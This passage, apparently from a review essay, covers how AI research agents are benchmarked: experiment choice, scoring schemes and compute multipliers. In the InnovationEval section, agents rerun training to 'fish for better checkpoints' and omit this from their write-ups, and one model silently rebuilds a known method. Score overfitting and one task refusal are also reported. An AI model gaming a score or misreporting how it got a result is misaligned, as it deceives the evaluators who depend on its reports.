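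The first team's code test is hard to judge. If the goal is to identify the cause, starting with the code takes 24.8 hours on average, compared with 5 hours for starting with the data. If the goal is to decide about the earlier experiments, the best plan still beats the code test by 19 hours. Both figures depend on there being exactly one cause. If the data could be bad and the code could also have a bug, finding bad data would not rule out the bug, and only the code test would help the team decide whether to trust its experiments. This is a realistic possibility, since SmolLM3's slow training turned out to have two causes. An evaluator who assumed a single cause would therefore wrongly exclude the code test from the acceptable set.

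An evaluator could also ask the agent to state its own probabilities, then check whether its choice makes sense given them. This would separate poor beliefs from poor choices, which need different remedies. The agent would have to commit itself before seeing the result, as Zhang and colleagues' robot-navigation system does with its prediction cards. Otherwise it could pick probabilities that justify whatever it did. The evaluator would also need to check the probabilities, for instance by measuring how well the agent predicts experimental results.

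### Explanations and experiments that nobody has listed

All of these calculations begin with a list of explanations and a list of possible experiments. Huan and colleagues state that methods for choosing between rival models require the true model to be among those considered. In research it often isn't, and much of a good researcher's skill lies in adding to the lists. Someone on the first team might read the logs and suspect a failing memory chip, or think of a way to test the splitting code in ten minutes instead of 24 hours. Either idea could be more useful than a perfect ranking of the original three tests, but the formula doesn't include the value of coming up with new ideas.

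Breese and Heckerman handle unlisted faults by adding an "all other" category, whose faults a service call repairs at a fixed price. This partly works for the training run too. Suppose the team reserves 10% for causes nobody has thought of, none of which would affect its earlier experiments, and scales the other probabilities down. If the data and learning-rate tests both come back negative, a bug is 64% likely instead of certain, and the 24-hour code test becomes worth running. But the 10% is a guess, and a research team can't pay a known fee to have any unknown problem fixed.

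A wrong list can also distort which data a researcher collects. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues warn in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that Bayesian methods measure uncertainty within a model and ignore the possibility that the model is wrong. In bad cases, the procedure keeps choosing nearly identical experiments. Their extreme example is a model that assumes a straight-line relationship, for which the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. An agent that assumed a straight line between learning rate and final loss would test only the lowest and highest rates, even though the best rate is usually in the middle.

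Perhaps for these reasons, few scientists have used the theory to plan real experiments. Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of almost no case in which anyone had formally applied it before an experiment. Nearly three decades later, Rainforth and colleagues listed successes in fields from psychology to physics, but still called the uptake modest, largely because of the heavy computation required.

### Excluding wasteful experiments

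An evaluator needs exact inputs to rank experiments exactly, but can often reject an experiment using very rough inputs. For example, changing the data, the learning rate and the code all at once would bring the loss down whichever of the three was to blame, so the expected information gain about the cause is zero whatever probabilities the evaluator assigns. The botched code test also has zero expected information gain, because it left the splitting switched off in both runs.

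The time an experiment takes can also rule it out. In the decision about the earlier experiments, knowing for certain whether there is a bug is worth at most 90 hours, whatever probability anyone gives to the bug, so a 200-hour test isn't worth running.

Some comparisons don't require probabilities either. According to Huan and colleagues, one experiment is always at least as informative as a second if a researcher could reproduce the second's results by adding random noise to the first's. If the second also costs more and offers no other benefit, no set of beliefs justifies choosing it.

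Steinhardt uses broad bands of probability and says that the figures in his examples are invented. Rough estimates are often enough to decide which task to do first. If one task takes 12 hours and succeeds 90% of the time, and another takes two hours and succeeds 65% of the time, the short one should come first under either of his assumptions about failure, and the estimates would have to be badly wrong to change that order. If failures appear only at the end of a task, starting with the short task avoids 4.2 hours of work on average, while starting with the long one avoids 0.2.

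Research agents can do this kind of screening without calculating any bits. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built an agent that checks its record of earlier attempts before each resource-intensive experiment. If it can't tell from the record whether the experiment is worthwhile, it runs a small pilot to test whatever is still uncertain, then goes ahead, revises the idea or drops it. On 25 machine-learning topics, the agent scored 0.674 overall, against 0.596 for the best rival system, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. A model graded the code, its execution and the analysis of results. The scores are evidence that the whole system works better, but Wei and colleagues did not check how many of the dropped experiments would have been worth running.

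## Scoring only the final result

Evaluators can avoid ranking experiments by scoring only the final result. They usually give the agent a measurable target and a budget, then score what it has when the budget runs out, regardless of which experiments it ran. They don't have to grade each choice of experiment, because a bad one uses up time the agent could have spent on a better one.

### Medals and reference solutions

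OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model and submits predictions, and the evaluator checks whether they would have won a medal on the human leaderboard. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 70.7% of the competitions with 24 hours for each, and 76.0% with 48 hours. The difference is four competitions, from a single run at each budget, so it may be luck. A rival system, MLEvolve, won fewer medals (65.3%) but more golds, 34.7% against 24.0% for Pro² Agent's 24-hour run. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much more a gold is worth than a bronze.

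In RE-Bench, published the same year, METR compared agents with experts who did the same work. It has seven research-engineering environments, in which 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Every environment has a starting solution and a reference solution. As *RSI-Atlas* (2026) explains, the agent never sees the reference, which serves only to put the scores on a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

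An agent that changes nothing gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. This scale lets an evaluator average a saving in seconds with a gain in accuracy.

The agents did better than the experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI research tasks of that period. Those agents are long out of date, but rankings in newer benchmarks still change with the budget.

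Evaluators lose information if they record only whether an agent beat a human. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems with no known best solution, the contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when Hu counted only whether they beat the median human.

### A hundred scientific problems

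*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) applies the method to 100 problems from 23 scientific domains. The agent receives a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. It can use development data while working, but according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), a separate set of hidden test cases determines the score.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67, and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent tried each problem only once, so the five-problem gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. Their lead over the other two is less likely to be.

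Both leaders passed the expert solution within two hours on average. The remaining ten hours could raise an agent's score but usually didn't change the headline count of wins. Xuan also found that the best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods established in the field.

### When the clock changes the ranking

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives credit for speed as well as quality. It has 29 machine-learning tasks, and each run lasts 24 hours. An agent can submit any number of solutions. It gets a validation score after each one, which measures performance on data reserved for feedback, but it never sees its score on the hidden tests.

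Bespoke Labs ranks the agents by the area under a curve of hidden-test score against time, divided by the length of the run:

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T

Here rᵢ is the hidden-test score of the submission with the best validation score so far, Δtᵢ is how long the agent holds that score, and T is the total time. The result is the agent's average score over the whole run. Scores go from 0 to 1, and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5.

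Suppose one agent averages 0.5 after two hours and never improves, while another averages 0.2 after two hours but 0.7 after twelve. Which agent has the higher average depends on when the evaluator ends the runs.

| Length of run | Fast starter | Late improver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 24 hours | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 36 hours | 0.47 | 0.52 |

At 24 hours, the late improver has a much better solution but still ranks second, because its slow start counts against it for the rest of the run. It takes the lead only after 27 hours.

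In the benchmark itself, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often began with a strong solution and had the higher hidden-test score for about the first three hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from then on, but didn't overtake Astra on the area measure until about hour 22. If the benchmark had ended after 12 hours, Astra would have ranked first by area and Fable first by final score. A company that will use the solution for a year should care more about its final quality, while one that needs a working solution by the afternoon should care about the early hours.

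Limits on money have the same effect as limits on time. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculated how their agents would rank under different spending caps per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, although DeepSeek's lead depends on how its tokens are priced. Li and colleagues found that a slightly higher score cost much more on their 36 long tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's best-of-three score averaged 0.790 at $89.90 per attempt, while GPT-5.5's averaged 0.772 at $16.50.

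### Overfitting to a visible score

An agent needs feedback to improve its work, but it can learn to raise its score without improving the work. Suppose it tries 60 changes to a model, none of which has any real effect, and chance alone moves each validation score by about half a percentage point (one standard deviation). The best of the 60 will look about 1.2 points better than the original. With only six changes, the best would look about 0.6 points better. In both cases, the average gain on new data is zero. This can happen without any cheating, because the agent picks the highest score, and chance tends to raise the highest of 60 scores more than the highest of six.

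An agent can overfit to the validation score, and a hidden-test score can reveal this. In one AutoResearchExam run, Fable 5.1 was trying to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. It submitted a version that scored better on validation but worse on the hidden test than the version before. Bespoke Labs reports the gap between the two scores for every agent, but warns that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the hidden tests may be harder.

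Evaluators also have to decide whether the agent picks its final submission. Bespoke Labs automatically selects the submission with the best validation score. Mang and colleagues make the agent choose its final patch because they regard that choice as part of a researcher's job. They then score only that patch on hidden workloads. An agent can therefore score better by passing over a patch whose development score looks suspiciously good.

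Developers can overfit in the same way if they keep adjusting a scaffold until its benchmark score rises. To avoid this, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, tuned their scaffold on three tasks that they left out of the benchmark. Their setup does less to prevent an agent from benefiting from lucky scores, because the agent can run the grading scripts during its attempt.

### Can an agent match a new paper?

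ResearchGym sets a harder target than a Kaggle medal. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that earned special recognition at leading conferences in 2025. They kept each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines (the older methods the paper's method had to beat), but removed the new method. The agent must devise its own method and try to beat the baselines, usually within 12 to 24 hours on one GPU. The five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on a different dataset or in a different setting.

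An agent built on GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the original paper's own method. The agent could therefore reach a very high standard but seldom did. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the REE results suggest that newer agents would do much better.

Garikaparthi and colleagues use a more generous scoring scale than RE-Bench's. They divide the agent's result by the paper's result without first subtracting the baseline from each. If the baseline is 80% accurate and the paper's method 90%, an agent that returns the baseline unchanged scores 0.89, whereas it would score 0 on RE-Bench's scale.

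Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can make a discovery comparable to a recent one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first task, inventing a better method of post-training, the training a language model receives after its initial training. The recent discovery used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and could not go online. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing baseline.

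Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Owen and Bye's early conclusion is that AI can't yet automate AI research.

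The agents had reported better results, but both had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, as in the example of the 60 useless changes. During the run, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye had to study how the agents had worked before they could judge the final scores.

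Owen and Bye also tested agents that had an easier task because they had some exposure to the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably encountered it in training. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, and Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 failed to match the original result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. They conclude that agents are still held back by how well they execute ideas, as well as by how well they come up with them. The results also show that this kind of test expires quickly, since a new model trained on the paper can score well from memory.

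### Two runs with the same score

Suppose two agents each have 24 hours to improve a program that identifies birds in photographs. The starting version is right on 70% of held-out photographs, and the reference solution is right on 80%.

The first agent spends three hours looking at photographs that the program gets wrong. It notices that the code crops them too tightly and often cuts off the bird's head. It corrects the cropping, trains the model four times and reaches 80%. The second agent doesn't look at any photographs. It trains 90 versions with different settings, and one that happens to use a wider crop reaches 80%.

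Both agents get a score of 1. The first chose its experiments well, while the second had enough computing power to succeed without choosing well. On a project where each training run takes six days, the second agent's approach would take too long. The first agent's experiments also showed why its change worked, so it can tell the team to check the cropping again when photographs arrive from a different camera.

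Now suppose the first agent has the same idea but makes a mistake in the new cropping code and ends at 74%, so its score falls to 0.4. An evaluator who sees only the scores will rank it below the agent that tried everything, even though the first agent made the best decision in either run.

Real benchmarks produce ties like this. *FML-bench* (2026) compares search strategies for research agents on 18 tasks. The most complex strategy, a four-stage tree search, achieved an average improvement of 0.193, and the simplest, autoresearch's keep-if-better loop, achieved 0.192, although the two searched in very different ways.

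Evaluators who look only at scores can also miss the best idea in a benchmark. One FrontierCS 2 task concerns a system for looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to rebuild failed disks. No other successful agent shortened the messages nearly as much, but GPT-6.1 Sol still scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues noticed the checksums only when they read the code.

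Repeating the runs helps to separate skill from luck. Li and colleagues tested seven models, and the gap between the strongest and weakest was 0.237 on the average of three attempts but only 0.122 on the best of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but did so less reliably. Repetition would not reveal the problem with the second bird agent, however, because trying 90 versions will probably work every time. An evaluator would have to limit or count its experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn do in TasteVal by measuring compute, or measure the process from the run logs.

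Bespoke Labs ran an experiment that comes closer to separating ideas from execution. It condensed the lessons of earlier runs into a one-sentence hint, then gave agents a short attempt at 22 tasks with the hint. Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.441 without a hint to 0.547 with one, about 70% of the way to its full-run score of 0.592. This suggests that Opus spent much of the full run's many hours finding out what to do. Muse Spark 1.3 rose only from 0.403 to 0.447, nearly matching its full-run score of 0.449. Better information about what to try seems to help some agents more than others.

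The number of solutions a model submitted did not explain its score on AutoResearchExam. Models that submitted more scored slightly lower on average, but the correlation of −0.26 is weak evidence because it covers only nine models. Agents can also run many private tests before submitting anything, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of how many experiments they ran.

### Optimisation and research

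All of these benchmarks arguably measure optimisation, which is only part of research. The agent receives a problem, a measure of success and usually a working program. The way the benchmarks are built narrows them further. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers and ended with five, partly because they needed work that a script could grade and a single GPU could run. They excluded theory and analysis, so a paper explaining why a popular method works would not have qualified.

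The agents' behaviour gives this objection some support. Li and colleagues describe current agents as "engineering optimizers", and the successful solutions in REE mostly reused known methods. But agents don't have to spend their time adjusting settings on these tasks. When Bespoke Labs had a model classify samples of the agents' work, 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds only tuned an existing method, compared with 7.0% of Fable 5.1's. Some of that difference may come from tuning that Fable did privately between submissions.

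One argument for scoring only the final result is that a lot of real research is optimisation. Mang and colleagues say that in much computer science research and development, a researcher takes a published system, changes one component and compares the result with the original. The ResearchGym papers fit this description, since each proposed a method and showed that it scored better than earlier ones. A new combination of old methods can also be valuable, and if it beats the expert's solution on a fair test, its users have little reason to mind that the methods aren't new.

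This defence works well when a laboratory already has a metric it trusts, such as the time needed to train a model to a given quality. It is weaker when a gain on a small model has to carry over to a large one. *MLS-Bench* addresses this problem with 140 tasks that require the agent to improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the gain holds in other settings and at other scales. The defence fails for problems like the unexplained jump in a training run's loss, where the team needs an explanation as well as a lower loss.

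Agents beat experts on most problems in REE but recovered at most 15% of a paper's gain in InnovationEval. This may be partly because an established solution leaves more room for easy improvements than a strong baseline does. The agents in REE were also newer, and InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, which may have been unusually hard to match. Running the REE agents on the SDPO task would not explain the difference, because the paper was probably in their training data. Epoch AI would need to choose a discovery made after the agents were trained.

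## Measuring how much compute good choices save

The two agents in the bird-photograph example had the same final score, but an evaluator could have told them apart by recording the GPU time each one needed. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to make that comparison. They define "experimental taste", or skill in choosing experiments, by the compute it saves, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the GPU time has twice the expert's taste.

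### One agent chooses and another writes the code

TasteVal has a separate coding agent carry out the experiments that the tested model describes. Otherwise, GPU time would depend on how often the tested model's code failed as well as on which experiments it chose. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task they left out of the benchmark. This task supplies about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and the researcher must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The training program stays the same apart from a few settings. The score is the trained model's average loss on clean text, with every language weighted equally even though the supply ranges from 1.47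 billion tokens of Mandarin to 12 million of Zulu.

A first experiment might give each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, and filter nothing out. The Zulu text would have to repeat more than four times to fill its share. Once the researcher has seen the loss in each language, several next steps are defensible. Removing spam and cookie notices might help all nine languages, while giving Zulu a smaller share would show whether the repetition helps.

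The coding agent must not make these decisions, or its judgement would affect another model's score. Another language model, acting as a monitor, therefore rejects descriptions that are too vague to implement without making further research decisions. It also rejects descriptions that dictate the code. A second monitor rejects reports that reveal hidden-test scores or suggest what to try next. The researcher can't look at the coding agent's work, but can ask another model whether an experiment is slow or stuck.

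Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40-hour budget, so a model can think for as long as the overall time limit allows. It runs one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching a score in half the time on the same chip. A second chip wouldn't give the same benefit, because a researcher who runs two experiments at once can't use the result of one to design the other.

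For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature. The experts then worked with the same budgets and coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

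### The compute multiplier

The multiplier compares the GPU time that the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach the score / model's hours to reach the score

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how many hours each run needed to reach the weaker run's final score, which the stronger run must have passed at some point. They count the weaker run as having needed its whole budget. Suppose each run has a budget of 40 hours. If the expert finishes behind the model, and the model first passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes behind, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

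Each model attempts each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. The arithmetic mean would be about 2.1, which would overrate a model that is four times slower as often as it is four times faster.

Counting the weaker run's whole budget makes the multiplier jump when two runs have nearly equal final scores. Suppose a model and an expert each have a 40-hour budget and make their last improvement at hour 25. The model's multiplier is 40/25 = 1.6 if it finishes slightly ahead and 25/40 = 0.63 if it finishes slightly behind. Averaging over many runs smooths out the jumps, but a small, consistent lead in final score can still produce a much larger lead in compute.

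The comparison also loses information when two runs are far apart in performance. A very weak model may never match even the expert's first submission, and its multiplier is then the same however badly it does. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, choosing the reference closest to it in release date, and then convert the result into expert units. If a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0's best runs, and those runs were 1.6 times as efficient as the experts, its multiplier would be 2.4. The figures for the newest models are partly indirect, and the conversion rate between references varies up to ninefold from task to task.

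A second measure, the performance multiplier, uses only final scores. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the best expert's final score as 1, much as in RE-Bench. An agent that ends at 1.5 has a performance multiplier of 1.5, whether it got there in one hour or forty. An agent that passes the expert's final score at hour 20 has a compute multiplier of 2 when compared directly with the expert, even if it then improves much further. Neither measure includes the tokens or money the agent spends on thinking.

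### Overtaking the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives some of their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
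| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 (0.55–1.13) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole interval for compute lies above 1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may also be more efficient than the experts, but the data are too uncertain to tell. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. A different selection of tasks would tend to move all the models up or down together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure.

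Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task. Leaving it out for every model and for the experts hardly changes their results, and Opus 5.5's multiplier becomes 2.25. An auditing agent also searched every run for broken rules, such as training on the validation data, and found none in the final submissions of the top four models in the table, so cheating doesn't explain the lead either.

The models were also much cheaper than the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary. For the price of one expert's run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

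### Two trends from the same runs

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier, calculated from the same runs, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration.

Both can be true because progress within a run slows down. Suppose the expert's score is 0.55 after 5 hours, 0.70 after 10, 0.85 after 20 and 1.00 after 40, so that each doubling of compute adds 0.15. A model that ends at 0.70 has matched the first 10 of the expert's 40 hours, so its compute multiplier is 0.25. A later model that works twice as fast as the expert throughout reaches 1.00 at hour 20 and ends at 1.15, so its compute multiplier is 2. The compute multiplier has risen eightfold, but the final score by only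 64%.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose by 63%.

The shape of the expert's curve may also explain some of the acceleration. An expert's score usually climbs fast in the first few hours, while there are easy improvements to make, so a weak model can improve its final score a lot and still match only a little more of the expert's time. From o1 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier more than doubled, while the compute multiplier went from 0.07 to 0.12, or from about three of the expert's hours to about five. Near the top of the curve, each small gain in score takes the expert many hours, so steady progress in final scores could look like a sudden acceleration in compute saved.

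The acceleration is still real for a laboratory that wants to know how much GPU time an agent would save it. But the trend is risky to extrapolate, because it depends on how the tasks reward extra work as well as on the models. The two measures may also differ less than they appear to. When Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a change in the performance trend, the most likely date was again the release of GPT-5.2, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

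The 3.0-month doubling time changed little in most of their checks. Comparing every model directly with the experts, changing which models linked the references, and dropping the two newest models each gave typical doubling times between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Shorter budgets made the doubling time longer but hardly changed the order of the models.

### How the experts and the models spent their hours

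The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, twice as many as Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. They usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments partway through. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea before the experiment finished unless there was a bug.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models were worse at deciding whether a gain was real. In the strongest human runs they reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This does relatively little harm in TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with low-noise scoring, but it would do more in the earlier example of 60 useless changes.

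Newer models make better use of a long budget. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their hidden-test score after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often adjusted the settings of their first working solution and made little further progress.

To find out whether the models were producing new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 submissions from 18 models. A submission was "tuned" if it adjusted the settings of an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published parts in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" if it used a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including the failed experiments. Composed submissions were the most common in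 runs with a compute multiplier of at least 0.5, and tuned ones were the most common below that.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the models' lack of inventions doesn't show that they lack an ability the experts have. It may only mean that 40 hours on one chip favours combining known methods well over inventing a new one.

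Models seem to choose experiments better when they reason longer. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a scaffold that prevented the model from waiting idly for an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens. With this scaffold, Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement, and each run cost 53% more.

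### Removing the split, then the metric

Separating the researcher from the coding agent could distort the results, because a researcher who can't see the code may miss something important. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the split, which is no detectable difference. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often and was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score.

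This is reassuring about Opus 4.8, but the interval for the ratio of the two results runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still matter a good deal. The test also covered only one model, the same one used as the coding agent. An expert who normally inspects data and code by hand might lose more from working through someone else's reports, and no expert attempted the tasks without the split.

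In a second test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric in four tasks. The model was told that a score existed but not how to calculate it, and it had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, but with so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. These figures also compare models working without the metric to experts who could see it, and the experts might have slowed down just as much without it.

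The models had no metric, so they built their own. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test, roughly as a researcher would. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Choosing what to measure is a large part of experimental design, and the standard version of TasteVal doesn't test it.

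### Predicting an experiment's result

A researcher who can confidently predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, because its expected information gain, in Lindley's terms, is close to zero. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 earlier runs on four tasks. A model read the task, the run's earlier experiments and their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted its validation score.

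Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to how much the scores in that run usually changed. If consecutive scores had typically differed by 0.04 and a prediction was wrong by 0.02, the error was 0.5. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because training is partly random. To estimate the size of this unavoidable error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each, which put the minimum at about 0.211.

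The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and that minimum. Errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Prediction has improved much more gradually than the compute multiplier has recently, so better prediction is probably not the main reason the multiplier rose. But the test may miss the kind of prediction that matters most. A researcher choosing between two experiments needs to know which will do better, and can get the order right while being wrong about both scores.

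### Is compute efficiency the same as taste?

TasteVal arguably measures something narrower than its name suggests. Like the benchmarks that score only the final result, it gives the agent a fixed problem and a trustworthy score, so it may mostly reward optimisation. An agent that knows enough standard recipes to start with a strong solution will also get a high multiplier, even if its later choices are mediocre.

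Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They claim to measure only the experimental part of research taste, and describe progress on their tasks so far as "shallow and moderate optimization". They also concede that research at the leading laboratories uses far more hardware, gets noisier feedback and requires coordination with others. Their tasks averaged 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, about twice the average for METR's earlier tasks. But they did the scoring themselves, and their tasks lack some of the most important features of frontier research.

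The narrower meaning matters most when someone uses the number in a forecast. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how quickly research taste improves as models become more capable. Under one forecaster's assumptions, taste doubles with about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, whereas TasteVal's recent trend implies a doubling every 4.6 points. With the faster rate, better taste alone makes AI research accelerate without limit in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The parameter covers all of research taste, so using TasteVal's rate assumes that models are improving as fast at picking problems as at designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that these forecasts are upper bounds if models are improving more slowly at picking problems.

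With 24 experts and eight tasks, the human baseline on each task is the best of about three attempts, while a model's result is an average over six. This favours the experts, so a model as good as a typical expert would score below 1. But three people are a tiny sample of a research field. If the baseline had included one more expert who was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the three on every task, Opus 5.5 would only have matched it.

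The experts may also have been uncomfortable with the format. The monitor rejected between five and six of their descriptions per run, usually for leaving out details, compared with one every two runs for Opus 5.5. The experts' rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU-hours, presumably because they learned what the monitor required. Rejections don't use GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't see them as clear evidence that the format held the experts back.

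### Letting the agent choose the question

Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that TasteVal and similar benchmarks all give the agent a problem, and tests what happens when the agent isn't given one. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and their code. For each paper, the agent proposed five small experiments, set a success threshold for each, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked the experiments by how much they deserved to be run. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies.

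A separate coding agent then tried to carry out every experiment, including those ranked last, with 45 minutes on one GPU for each. The evaluator can therefore see the results of experiments the research agent would have skipped, which a normal research run can't provide. This is practical only because the experiments are so small.

Three model judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. When Kanke asked the models to list obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, 44% of all the proposed experiments appeared on the lists. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all wrote the same experiment first.

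The agents were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the one the agent wrote down first. The agents' forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals, so reading the code and searching the literature had not noticeably helped.

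Grading these agents by how often their experiments succeeded would be a mistake, because the agents set their own thresholds for success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol met theirs in 25% of their sound experiments, against 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, largely because they set stricter tests. For one paper, four agents tested the same idea and all four results supported it. Three agents had set a threshold of 5 percentage points and met it, while the fourth had set a threshold of 8 and missed it.

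Kanke's results don't fit neatly with those from TasteVal, where several of the same models match or beat experts. But they are weaker evidence about choice than they might seem. The agents knew that all five experiments would go ahead, so their rankings could not affect which ones were run. In addition, language models judged the experiments' value, and two of these models had also proposed some of the experiments.

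### The same loop with and without one researcher's judgement

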